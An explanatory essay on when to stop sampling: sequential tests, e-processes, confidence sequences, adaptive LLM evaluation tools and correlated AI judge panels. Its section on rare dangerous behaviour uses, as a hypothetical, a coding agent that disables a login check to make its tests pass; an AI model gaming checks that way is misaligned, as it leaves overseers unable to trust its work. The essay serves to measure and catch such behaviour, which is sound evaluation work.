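Suppose two engineers each collect nine votes to merge and three against. One had planned to ask exactly 12 judges, and the other had planned to continue until the third vote against. Each tests whether judges are evenly divided, against the alternative that most would merge. If judges are evenly divided, the chance of nine or more approvals is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. Only the second result is significant at the 5% level, although the votes are identical. Dennis Lindley and Lawrence Phillips used the same numbers in 1976 to argue that something must be wrong with such tests.

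A Bayesian updates a prior, which is the probability she gave each possibility before seeing the data, and gets a posterior:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the votes if A is true / probability of the votes if B is true)

A stopping plan that depends only on the votes already seen multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so that number cancels. If both engineers start by treating every share of judges who would merge, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely, they both end up 95% sure that most judges would merge. The argument doesn't apply if an engineer stopped because of something the votes don't show, such as a private warning from a colleague.

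Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it goes wrong in repeated use, object that this gives a determined researcher too much freedom. Suppose judges are evenly divided and an engineer with the same flat prior keeps collecting votes until her 95% Bayesian interval excludes 50%. The interval will eventually exclude it, for the same reason that repeating a significance test without limit as votes come in always produces a false alarm.

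Bayesians answer that a flat prior is wrong for someone who thinks an exact tie is a real possibility, because it gives any single value, including a tie, a probability of zero. If she instead gives the tie a prior probability of 50%, and the tie is true, the chance that she will ever reach odds of 19 to 1 against it is at most 1 in 19, no matter when she checks or how long she continues.

A frequentist test limits the error rate for every possible truth covered by its hypotheses, but only if the researcher follows her stopping plan. Bayesian probabilities are correct on average under any stopping plan, provided that the prior matches the cases she actually meets. Suppose the engineer starts each review with even odds that the change is safe and stops when the votes against it lead by four. She will conclude that the change is unsafe with a probability of 97%. If nine in ten of the changes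 she reviews are safe, only 77% of those she rejects this way will be unsafe. Wald's error rates of 3.3% for both safe and unsafe changes would still be correct, but they don't measure the share of her rejections that are mistakes, which is almost a quarter here.

A good prior also corrects exaggerated results. An analyst who knew Liu and Garrison's mix of useful and useless drugs could use it as the prior and shrink each early result toward a realistic size. Goodman and his co-authors recommended shrinkage for single trials. Bayesian stopping rules are already used to test AI models. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), for instance, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that uses them.

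### Betting against a hypothesis

A frequentist can also get a guarantee that holds for any stopping plan. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

The engineer wants to know whether comparable judges are evenly divided. She starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each verdict, bets 40% of her money at even odds that the judge will vote to merge. A vote to merge multiplies her money by 1.4, and a vote against multiplies it by 0.6. If judges are evenly divided, her money stays the same on average, so a large gain is evidence that they aren't.

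How often could she turn one dollar into 20 through luck alone? Suppose she decides to quit as soon as she has $20. If her chance of getting there were more than 1 in 20, her average winnings would exceed the dollar she began with, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance is therefore at most 5%, no matter how many bets she makes. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939:

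P(money ever reaches 1/α times the starting amount) ≤ α

van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, put it in terms of doubling: the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is no better than 50–50.

The engineer can now check her total after every vote and reject the hypothesis of an even split as soon as she reaches $20. Nine consecutive votes to merge would be enough. Her actual 6–4 split would leave her with 98 cents, so it is no evidence of a majority for merging. If 70% of comparable judges favor merging, she will need between 36 and 41 votes on average.

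She may change her stake based on earlier votes, as long as she sets it before seeing the next one. If she doesn't know which side is ahead, she can put 50 cents on each and add up the two amounts. She can also pause, ask her manager for a bigger budget, and then continue. A group-sequential design doesn't allow an unplanned extension like that.

Statisticians call her money an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies the idea to scoring language models, defines an e-process as a quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the researcher stops. Dividing 1 by the e-process gives an anytime-valid p-value, so $20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The odds in Wald's test are also an e-process. If a change is unsafe, a vote to merge has a probability of 0.3 and multiplies the odds by 7/3, while a vote against has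 a probability of 0.7 and multiplies them by 3/7. The average factor is 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1, as in a fair bet.

### Confidence sequences and what they cost

To estimate the share of judges who would merge, the engineer can play the same game against every possible share at once, with stakes and payouts that would make each game fair if its share were the true one. After each vote, she keeps the shares against which she has never reached $20. The shares she keeps form an interval, and the intervals from successive votes form a confidence sequence. The probability that every interval in the sequence contains the true share is at least 95%. Darling and Robbins introduced the idea in 1967, according to *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026). An ordinary confidence interval's guarantee applies to a sample size chosen in advance and may fail if the data determine when to stop (Hsu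 and Shekhar, 2026, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*).

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary intervals because they have to hold at every vote, including those still to come. How much wider depends on the betting strategy. A simple one is to divide the dollar evenly among all possible guesses about the true share. After h votes to merge among n, the amount won against a candidate share m is:

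1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, h) × m^h × (1 − m)^(n − h)]

C(n, h) is the number of orders in which the votes could have arrived. The table compares the shares that are still below $20 with ordinary 95% intervals when 60% of the votes are to merge.

| Votes | Ordinary interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% to 83% | 19% to 92% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50% to 69% | 44% to 75% | 1.6 |
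| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 54% to 65% | 1.8 |

The engineer would need about 300 votes to make the confidence sequence as narrow as the ordinary interval from 100. This ratio keeps growing as votes accumulate, but very slowly.

A more focused bet gives up less of the chance of detecting an effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out that a strategy spread over many possible effect sizes wastes part of the permitted error on sizes that don't occur. Van Meer and Koning report that the chance of detecting an effect at the planned end of a study falls only slightly, and falls least when the researcher guesses the size of the effect correctly. An engineer who expects about 70% of judges to favor merging should bet mostly on shares near 70%.

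If an engineer is certain that she will never collect more than three batches of 100 votes, a group-sequential design is the better choice. After 300 votes, the O'Brien–Fleming schedule requires 168 on one side to exclude an even split, whereas the simple confidence sequence requires about 180. But if the count is 165, she can collect a fourth batch and test again only if she used the confidence sequence, because the group-sequential design has by then used up its full 5% allowance for false positives.

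## When has a model been sampled enough in an evaluation?

An evaluation gives an AI model a set of test items and scores its answers. A language model's output is partly random, so the model can solve a problem on one try and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often give it each item several times, which multiplies the number of calls to the model. In an example from Pilditch, testing one model on 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repeats per item takes a million calls.

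A fixed number of repeats is too many for some items and too few for others. Suppose the engineer tests a new model for her coding agent by running it ten times on each of 200 problems. Ten runs leave a standard error of 16 percentage points on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 3 points on one it solves 99% of the time, where most of the runs just repeat the result of the first few.

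If she needs only the average score, repeats have another limit. The average depends partly on which problems are in the test and partly on how the model happened to answer them. With N problems and K runs of each, its variance is:

B/N + W/(N × K)

B is the variance of the success rates between problems, and W is the variance of a single run on a problem, averaged over the problems. Extra runs per problem reduce only the term containing W. If the success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, one run of each of the 200 problems gives a standard error of 3.5 points, and ten runs of each give 2.2 points. Running 2,000 different problems once each would take the same number of runs as the ten repeats and give 1.1 points.

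### Stopping when the interval is narrow

The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop, described by Pilditch, stops sampling when the 97% credible interval for the success rate is narrower than a limit the user sets. It recalculates this interval after each batch of results. The interval contains the success rate with 97% probability, given the results and the prior. A limit of 0.05 means the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way.

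The program applies this rule at two levels. It stops repeating a problem once the interval for that problem is narrow enough, and at the group level it stops testing a model on a whole task and skips the rest. The group calculation treats the problems' success rates as draws from a common distribution. It pulls the estimate for a problem with few runs toward the group's average and keeps the estimate for a problem with many runs close to that problem's own results.

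Users define the groups. If the engineer puts easy and hard problems in one group, a precise average may hide poor results on the hard ones. The group and item levels also need different limits. A single pass/fail problem would need nearly 60 successes in a row to get an interval narrower than five points, so a five-point limit at the item level would never take effect with ten repeats per problem.

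Sometimes even the group's interval would need an impractical number of runs to narrow to the limit. As a fallback, optstop fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops when the line is almost flat and shows no sign of steepening. But an interval's width shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so the line eventually flattens whether or not the estimate is precise. If an evaluation ends this way, the engineer should report the interval's final width rather than the limit she set.

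The program uses stricter stopping rules when the measured success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, and the fallback requires a line five times flatter. Otherwise, a string of failures would quickly produce a narrow interval near zero, and the program might stop before the model's first rare success.

### What the validation showed

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three types of score with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items and ten repeats, or about 2,000 trials. The program ran every trial and recorded where it would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the shortened run with the full one on the same data. The table shows the share of trials saved. Two of the figures, for high pass/fail scores and low ratings, are calculated from the published averages.

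| Type of score | Low performance | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 84% | 59% | 77% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| Continuous score | 97% | 93% | 95% |

The shortened runs' scores differed from the full runs' by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch also ran item-by-item equivalence tests. Six of the nine settings passed on their own, and the other three were inconclusive until Pilditch pooled all nine.

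These savings depend on how many trials were originally planned. Pilditch also drew ordinary random samples the same size as the shortened runs, and for pass/fail and continuous scores their averages were within 0.017 of the full result. So optstop saved trials by determining during the run how many were needed, not by getting more information from each one. Without it, the engineer would have had to guess the number.

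The method assumes the results within a group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, and that the items arrive in random order. If the items run from easy to hard, the program may stop before it reaches the hard ones. Inspect, the evaluation software that optstop works with, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default. When Pilditch replayed the data in 15 random orders, the savings for 0–10 ratings rose from 57–92% to 96–97%, so the stopping point for such ratings depends heavily on the order.

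The interval is also easy to misread, because it describes the average over the items tested and largely ignores the chance that other items would have been easier or harder. In simulations where Pilditch knew the average for the whole population of items, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and to the program's indirect way of estimating the population average. But the choice of items could explain nearly all of the gap. In these simulations, it contributed as much variance as the randomness of the answers, and an interval that ignored this variance would contain the population average 82% of the time.

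The difference can be large. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, optstop stopped after 815 of 1,980 trials, with a margin of about 2.5 points for the 198 questions in the test. A rough calculation from the same figures gives a margin of about 6 points for questions of that kind in general, and finishing the remaining trials would hardly reduce it. An engineer who wants to predict how a model will do on next month's work would therefore do better to use the saved runs on new problems.

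### Rare dangerous behavior needs its own rule

In a safety evaluation, a "success" may be the very thing the evaluator fears, such as a coding agent that disables the login check to make its tests pass. Suppose the engineer runs 300 independent trials and it never happens. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no case would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

She therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. An agent that made 1,000 changes a day at that rate would disable the check about ten times a day. At the same confidence level, n clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so she would need about 3,000 clean trials to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 and about 30,000 for one in 10,000.

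A limit on the interval's width is a poor substitute for this calculation. About 60 clean trials narrow the interval to five points, but the behavior could still occur in one trial in twenty. The extra caution in optstop lowers the target to one point, which takes a few hundred clean trials and still leaves rates near 1% possible. For numerical stability, the program's group model for pass/fail scores also keeps every item's success rate at or above 0.25%, so it can't estimate a rate of one in ten thousand, however long it runs.

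None of the nine validation settings tested the extra caution, because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data in which 0.65% of trials succeeded. The program stopped after 910 trials with the extra caution and estimated a rate of 0.8%, compared with 120 trials and an estimate of 2.7% without it. But in that test the caution applied to any estimate below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. At the default threshold, the early estimate of 2.7% would be too high to trigger the caution, so the program would still stop after 120 trials.

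The engineer should instead decide which rate she needs to rule out, calculate how many clean trials that takes, and stop at that number or when the behavior first appears. With 300 trials, a model that misbehaves at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing. But the trials have to be independent. If she used 30 prompts ten times each, and the behavior depended entirely on the prompt, she would have only 30 independent trials, and up to 9.5% of such prompts could still trigger it.

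### Guarantees that hold at every look

Unlike optstop, several methods from 2026 use the betting approach to provide an anytime-valid guarantee, but they answer different questions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does badly on some kind of input. *CELEUS* and Hsu and Shekhar's method estimate a model's average score. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) ranks several models on a leaderboard. The table shows what each method guarantees when the user sets the error rate at 5%.

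| Method | Guarantee, at every look | Reported saving | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | At most a 5% chance of reporting a weakness that doesn't exist | No single figure; sometimes 20 cases were enough | GPQA questions with simulated weaknesses; 81 clinical notes |
| *CELEUS* | At least a 95% chance that every interval contains the average score | 54%, 60% and 62% fewer labels than a standard betting method | SST-2, MMLU and AG News, three large sets of classification and exam questions |
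| Hsu and Shekhar | The same | No single figure | Synthetic data only |
| Khosravi and Huo | At least a 95% chance that every statement about rank is right | Each model's top-three status settled with 6.2% of a full MMLU evaluation | Published results of 395 models |

Zhou and colleagues let an auditor choose what to sample next based on earlier results. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the model meets a minimum score on every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of inputs. At each step, the auditor picks a group where the model might fall short, draws a random case from it, and bets that the model will fail. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, however the auditor picks the groups. Turning $1 into $20 is therefore strong evidence that the model falls short on at least one group.

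A small audit can succeed if the auditor concentrates on the category where the model is weakest. In the clinical notes, a language model extracted facts such as whether a patient had stable housing. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in the worst category, below the required minimum of 83%. An auditor who bet on that category from the start, using the model's true accuracy there, would multiply her money by 0.42/0.17, or 2.5, after each error and by 0.58/0.83, or 0.7, after each correct answer. She would need about 20 cases on average to reach $20.

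Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. The auditor has to set a budget of cases beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the budget is used up. In their experiments, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a weakness. The cases also aren't representative, so the auditor can't use them to estimate the model's average accuracy.

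*CELEUS* suits an evaluator who has many unlabeled items and needs an average. A smaller model first predicts how likely each answer is to be wrong. The program then tends to pick the items whose predictions are likely to be furthest off, and uses each item's label to correct the estimated total. It divides each correction by the item's chance of selection, so that picking these items more often doesn't bias the result.

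The savings of 54% to 62% are relative to another anytime-valid method. *CELEUS* still needed 3,156 to 5,840 labels for an interval five points wide, while an ordinary interval of that width needs at most about 1,540 if the evaluator fixes the sample size beforehand. It also saves labels but not model responses, because the model under test must first answer every item in the pool. The pool must be large, too. With the paper's settings, the allowance for the difference between the pool and the wider population uses up all five points if the pool has fewer than about 3,500 items, even if the evaluator labels them all.

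The guarantee is still worth having. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, used the results so far both to group the items and to calculate its interval. *CELEUS* reports simulations in which Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time.

Hsu and Shekhar also try to reduce the number of model calls. They use earlier models' results on the same questions to predict where the new model will succeed, and choose the next question accordingly. No selection method was best on all their synthetic data, and random selection was often competitive. The predictions were less useful when the new model differed from the earlier ones. If a method rarely picks certain questions, the bets must be smaller, because one surprising answer to such a question has a large effect on the estimate. The engineer could reasonably start with random selection.

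Leaderboards raise the additional problem of many comparisons at once. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times as results arrived. Standard methods designed for a single look made at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their own method. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets that the first will outscore the second, and another bets the reverse.
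2. For each possible ordering of the models, including ties, a program averages the winnings of the gamblers who should lose if that ordering is right.
3. It discards an ordering when this average reaches 20 times the starting stake.
4. It reports only what all the remaining orderings agree on.

An evaluator can stop testing a model once the question about that model is settled. The 6.2% figure is so low because most of the 395 models were far from third place and dropped out early. For the top twenty alone, the same question took 31% of a full evaluation, because close rivals take more items to separate. Halfway through MMLU, the method had settled half of the real differences among the top twenty, but halfway through the smaller ARC-Challenge it had settled almost none. The evaluator also has to fix the list of models beforehand and present the items in random order.

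### Repeated answers to a single question

In self-consistency, an engineer asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. The original version used the same number of samples for every question. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan et al., 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which stops sampling once the leading answer is very likely to stay ahead.

If a model has two possible answers and gives the same one in all k samples, the probability that this is its more common answer is 1 − 1/2^(k+1), assuming a flat prior. Three identical answers give 93.75% and four give 96.9%, so a program with a 95% threshold would stop after four. If the answers split 6 to 4, the probability is only 73%, and the program would keep sampling. Across 17 sets of reasoning and coding problems and three models, Aggarwal and colleagues used up to 7.9 times fewer samples, and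 average accuracy fell by less than 0.1%.

When there are many possible answers, the exact calculation becomes impractical. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* proves that a program can do nearly as well by tracking the counts of only the two most frequent answers, if the required confidence is high.

Finding the most common answer takes fewer samples than measuring how often the model gives it. Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Knowing When to Stop*, studied the second problem for models that turn plain-language questions into SQL database queries. They ran GPT-4.1 100 times on each of 127 questions and checked whether each query returned the right table. They defined consistency as the share of runs with the more common verdict (right or wrong), and counted it as converged when it stayed within five percentage points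 over the next 30 runs.

They then trained small statistical models to detect convergence from the number of runs so far, the current consistency and its recent variation. The best model was typically off by about 8 runs in identifying the first converged run. A rule adapted from Adaptive-Consistency, which stops when a credible interval is narrow enough, was off by about 13, even after tuning. The trained model also used 35% fewer calls in total than the rule. The reduction was largest on questions that converged early, and the model sometimes used more calls than the rule on questions that converged late.

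Convergence in this sense is a form of stability and doesn't guarantee precision. A running average settles partly because each new run has less weight. If a model gets a question right half the time, the margin of error after 70 runs is about 12 points, but the next 30 runs will often move the average by less than five points.

A question that the model gets wrong 100 times out of 100 also counts as perfectly consistent. Anavi and colleagues could identify such failures because they had the correct queries. In ordinary use, an AI judge would have to decide whether each result was right. The trained model still performed well when the researchers reversed 15% of the verdicts at random. But if a judge made the same mistake on every run, measured consistency would reach 100% just as quickly as with a judge that was always right.

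## When is another judge worth asking?

The engineer with the login change doesn't need to know exactly what share of judges would approve it. She has to merge the change or send it back, and another verdict helps only if it improves that choice. She should therefore ask again when:

expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding after one more verdict > price of the verdict

The left side is called the value of information. It depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which agreement, stability and precision don't measure.

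### One more vote on the login change

Suppose merging an unsafe change would cost the team $2,000 in repairs, and sending back a safe one would cost $500 in delay. Merging then has the lower expected cost whenever the change is more than 80% likely to be safe. As in the example of Wald's test, the odds start even and each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. After the 6–4 vote, the change is 84.5% likely to be safe. If the engineer decides now, she merges it, at an expected cost of 15.5% × $2,000, or $310.

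If an eleventh judge voted to merge, the probability would rise to 92.7% and she would still merge. If that judge voted against, it would fall to 70% and she would send the change back. The eleventh vote therefore matters only if it goes against the change, which can happen in two ways:

- The change is unsafe and the judge votes against it. This has a probability of 15.5% × 70%, or 10.9%, and saves $2,000.
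- The change is safe and the judge votes against it anyway. This has a probability of 84.5% × 30%, or 25.3%, and costs $500.

On average, the vote saves $217 and costs $127, for a net gain of about $90. An automated review at Anthropic's average price of $15–25 would be worth buying.

Now suppose the eleventh judge votes to merge. A twelfth vote against would only bring the probability back to 84.5%, which is still above 80%, so the engineer would merge the change either way. The expected cost is $146 before the twelfth vote and the same after it, averaged over both possible verdicts. A vote that can't change the decision doesn't help her make it, although it might help her measure how accurate her judges are.

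Two votes together can have value when neither has any alone. If the twelfth and thirteenth judges both voted against the change, the probability would fall to 70% and she would send it back. A plan to buy up to two more votes is worth about $30. At $20 a vote, it costs about $27 on average, because she buys the thirteenth only if the twelfth is against the change. If she considered only the next vote, she would miss this small gain.

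### Paying for a second label

Researchers studied this problem for human judges long before AI judges existed. When online marketplaces made it cheap to pay strangers to label data, *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) examined when it is worth buying several labels for the same item. The table uses the paper's formula for majority-vote accuracy, assuming independent labelers and two possible answers.

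| Accuracy of each labeler | 1 label | 3 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

Going from three labels to eleven raises the accuracy of the majority vote by 14 points if labelers are right 70% of the time, but by less than three points if they are right 90% of the time. If they are right less than half the time, extra labels make the majority vote less accurate. A panel can also do worse than its best member. If three labelers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, so a buyer who knew which labeler was best would do better to ask only that one.

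In simulations by Sheng and colleagues, spending extra labels on the items with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than giving every item the same number of labels. Suppose labelers are right 60% of the time and an item has 600 positive labels and 400 negative ones. The majority is almost certainly right, but the votes will always look mixed, so this rule wastes money by continuing to buy labels for the item. It also never goes back to an item whose first three labels all gave the same wrong answer.

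Their better rule estimates the chance that the majority is wrong. With a flat prior, that chance is 31% for a 2–1 split, 6% for 3–0, and practically zero for 600–400. They compared the rules by training classifiers on the resulting labels for 12 data sets, with simulated labelers who were right 60% of the time. The classifiers' average accuracy was 73.7% when every item got the same number of labels and 76.4% with the better rule. It rose to 79.5% when the rule also considered how uncertain the classifiers' predictions were for each item. The simulated labelers made independent mistakes, and Sheng and colleagues noted that real ones probably would not.

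### Predicting the remaining votes in Galaxy Zoo

Volunteers on the website Galaxy Zoo sort pictures of galaxies into types such as elliptical and spiral. By 2012 they had cast more than 34 million votes on 886,000 objects, and many of those votes only confirmed what earlier ones had settled. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) describes a program that decides after each vote whether to ask for another. The program predicts the next vote and the final classification from the votes so far and 453 measurements that image-analysis software had taken from each picture.

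Considering only the next vote works badly here, because for some galaxies even ten identical votes in a row would not change the program's answer, so no single vote appears to have any value. Considering every possible sequence of votes would take too long, because a galaxy in the data could have as many as 95 votes. The program simulates 2,000 ways the voting might continue and finds the best point to stop in each. It collects another vote if stopping at these later points is better on average than stopping now, after subtracting the price of the votes.

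This method overestimates the value of further votes because it chooses each simulation's stopping point based on how that simulation ends. Kamar and colleagues also tried a more cautious version that used one stopping point for all the simulations. That version underestimated the value of further votes and did worse when votes were cheap.

In a test on 1,000 galaxies with 44,350 recorded votes, the program reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes. With 47%, it was as accurate as a program that used all the votes. When the researchers set a high price per vote, none of their methods did better than collecting no votes and relying on the image measurements.

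"Accurate" here means the program correctly predicted the full crowd's eventual verdict. Experts agreed with the crowd's classifications in more than 90% of cases, so the crowd was a reasonable guide, but a stopping rule trained on its verdicts also learns the crowd's mistakes.

Several other projects have used the same idea. Zooniverse's *Optimizing for interest* (2013) describes a method by Tamsyn Waterhouse, a Google researcher, that values each classification by roughly how much information it adds and tries to reach a decision with as few classifications as possible. Stopping early on easy pictures leaves volunteers with a harder mix. *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science* describes a study in which thousands of Galaxy Zoo volunteers helped with harder, more informative pictures, while a program wrote messages to keep them motivated.

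### When the judges really disagree

Voters never reach a consensus on some galaxies. Galaxy Zoo's designers required at least 80% of voters to agree on a galaxy's type, and Kamar and colleagues labeled the remaining galaxies "undecidable". Their program could earn credit for predicting this outcome, which favored collecting no more votes on a galaxy when people would stay divided.

A 600–400 split among 1,000 raters can mean two things. If the question has a definite answer and each person has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority is almost certainly right. If people see the same thing but apply different standards, the split itself is the result to report, and more raters would measure its size but wouldn't remove it.

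The vote count can't show which explanation is correct. The engineer can first consider whether the question has a definite answer. Whether an attacker can skip the password check does, but whether the code is easy to read may not. She can also ask some judges again without showing them anyone else's verdict. Judges who often contradict themselves are probably making errors. If the judges instead repeat their verdicts and give reasons based on different standards, she needs to choose a standard, and another judge would be of little use.

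### How many votes is a panel worth?

In the worked example, judges made mistakes independently. To cover judges who don't, let a judge's error on an item be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let v be the variance of one judge's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two judges. When ρ is 0, one judge's mistakes give no information about another's, and when ρ is 1, the two are always wrong on the same items.

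The panel's average error is the sum of k errors divided by k. The variance of that sum contains k terms of v, one for each judge, and k(k − 1) terms of ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives:

variance of the average = v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With independent judges, the variance would be v divided by their number. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore:

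effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. The table shows the result for several correlations, including those measured in two studies of AI judges.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.21 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Upper limit | None | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

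In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common answer served as the reference label. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 effective votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges.

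All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%). If their errors were independent, we would expect that to happen on less than one pair. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was right on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on 29.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

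Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On RewardBench, a set of questions about which of two answers is better, the majority was right 92.7% of the time and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

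Models from different companies can still be strongly correlated. The most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, at 0.60, while pairs from the same company averaged about 0.44. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Better judges can share more of their mistakes

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem with newer models. Their main panel of ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and was worth 3.5 effective votes. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time on 400 RewardBench questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 effective votes. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as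 independent judges would have.

The strong panel's majority was still more accurate, at 93.3%, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges that had 3.8 effective votes. Hossain and colleagues warn that effective votes measure lost independence and don't predict how accurate the majority will be. An engineer who chose judges only to maximize effective votes could fill her panel with weak judges that make unrelated mistakes.

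The average correlation can also hide a group of judges that fail together. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed reference labels on items where judges that favor an answer because of its position already supported the wrong side. Reversing 20% of labels lowered the correlation between the judges' votes from 0.22 to 0.07 and made the panel appear to be worth 6.0 votes instead of 3.4, although its majority had become less reliable.

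The damage is easier to predict in tests of whether one AI system is better than another. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, a careless analyst might count 1,000 independent votes. Counting votes this way on one category of RewardBench questions produced a significant difference in 79% of simulated comparisons. The figure was 52% when Hossain and colleagues treated each pair of answers as a single observation.

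A panel with few effective votes can still be very accurate. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product information, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. But an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts found none wrong, so an error rate above 3% is unlikely for unanimous verdicts. The expert overturned 12 of 300 split verdicts.

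Two differences may explain why unanimity was more reliable here than on Kohli's panel. Reading a color from a product listing is usually more clear-cut than deciding what one sentence implies about another. The audited verdicts had also passed an extra test by matching a label from the program that created the data. The reliability of unanimity varies by task, so an engineer can't assume that a rate measured on one task will hold on another.

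### Why more votes can't fix a shared mistake

A sequential test that assumes independence counts every repetition of a shared mistake as new evidence, so it stops too soon. Suppose that on 39% of changes all the judges share a single verdict, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they vote independently with the same accuracy. Any two judges' errors then have a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel. If the first four judges agree, Wald's test with the boundary from the earlier example would stop and give a 97% chance that they are right, when the actual chance is 77%. After ten unanimous votes the actual chance would fall to 71%, because such a long run of agreement is more likely when the judges are repeating one another.

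Waiting for more votes can reduce independent errors, but it can't remove an error that every judge makes. Suppose that all judges are wrong on the same 5% of changes, and that on the other 95% each judge is independently right 70% of the time. The table shows what happens if the engineer stops when one side is ahead by four votes or by eight.

| Lead required | Error rate if judges were independent | Actual error rate |
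|---|---|---|
| Four votes | 3.3% | 8.1% |
| Eight votes | 0.1% | 5.1% |

No boundary brings the error rate below 5%. Voting also ends fastest when the judges share a mistake, because the first four always agree. About 20% of the decisions that take only four votes are wrong. An engineer who checked only long, close votes for errors would miss these cases.

Kohli also tested whether more sophisticated ways of combining the votes would help. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even when they used reference labels to set the weights. To get below the floor, the engineer needs evidence that isn't subject to the judges' shared mistake. For the login change, she could run a test that tries to log in without a password.

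### Adding judges only while they help

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, avoid the assumption of independence by measuring what each judge adds to the ones already on the panel. Their method needs a set of items with reference labels and one verdict from every candidate judge on each item. It then works as follows:

1. A program divides most of the labeled items into a fitting set and a validation set, and keeps the rest for a final test.
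2. For each pattern of verdicts from the current panel, it uses the fitting set to estimate the probability of each answer. For example, when judge A approves and judge B objects, the change might be safe 60% of the time.
3. It tries adding each unused judge and measures how much the prediction error falls on the validation set. The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the reference label, averaged over the items.
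4. It adds the judge with the largest gain, after any deduction for price, if that gain exceeds a threshold. The default is 0.005.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no remaining judge exceeds the threshold.

The program then searches again within each kind of item the user named in advance. A judge that adds little overall may be good at spotting one kind of failure, and the program can call that judge only for the kinds of items where it helps. The program must be able to recognize the kind of item before making the call, so the user could name "changes to login code" but not "changes that turn out to be unsafe."

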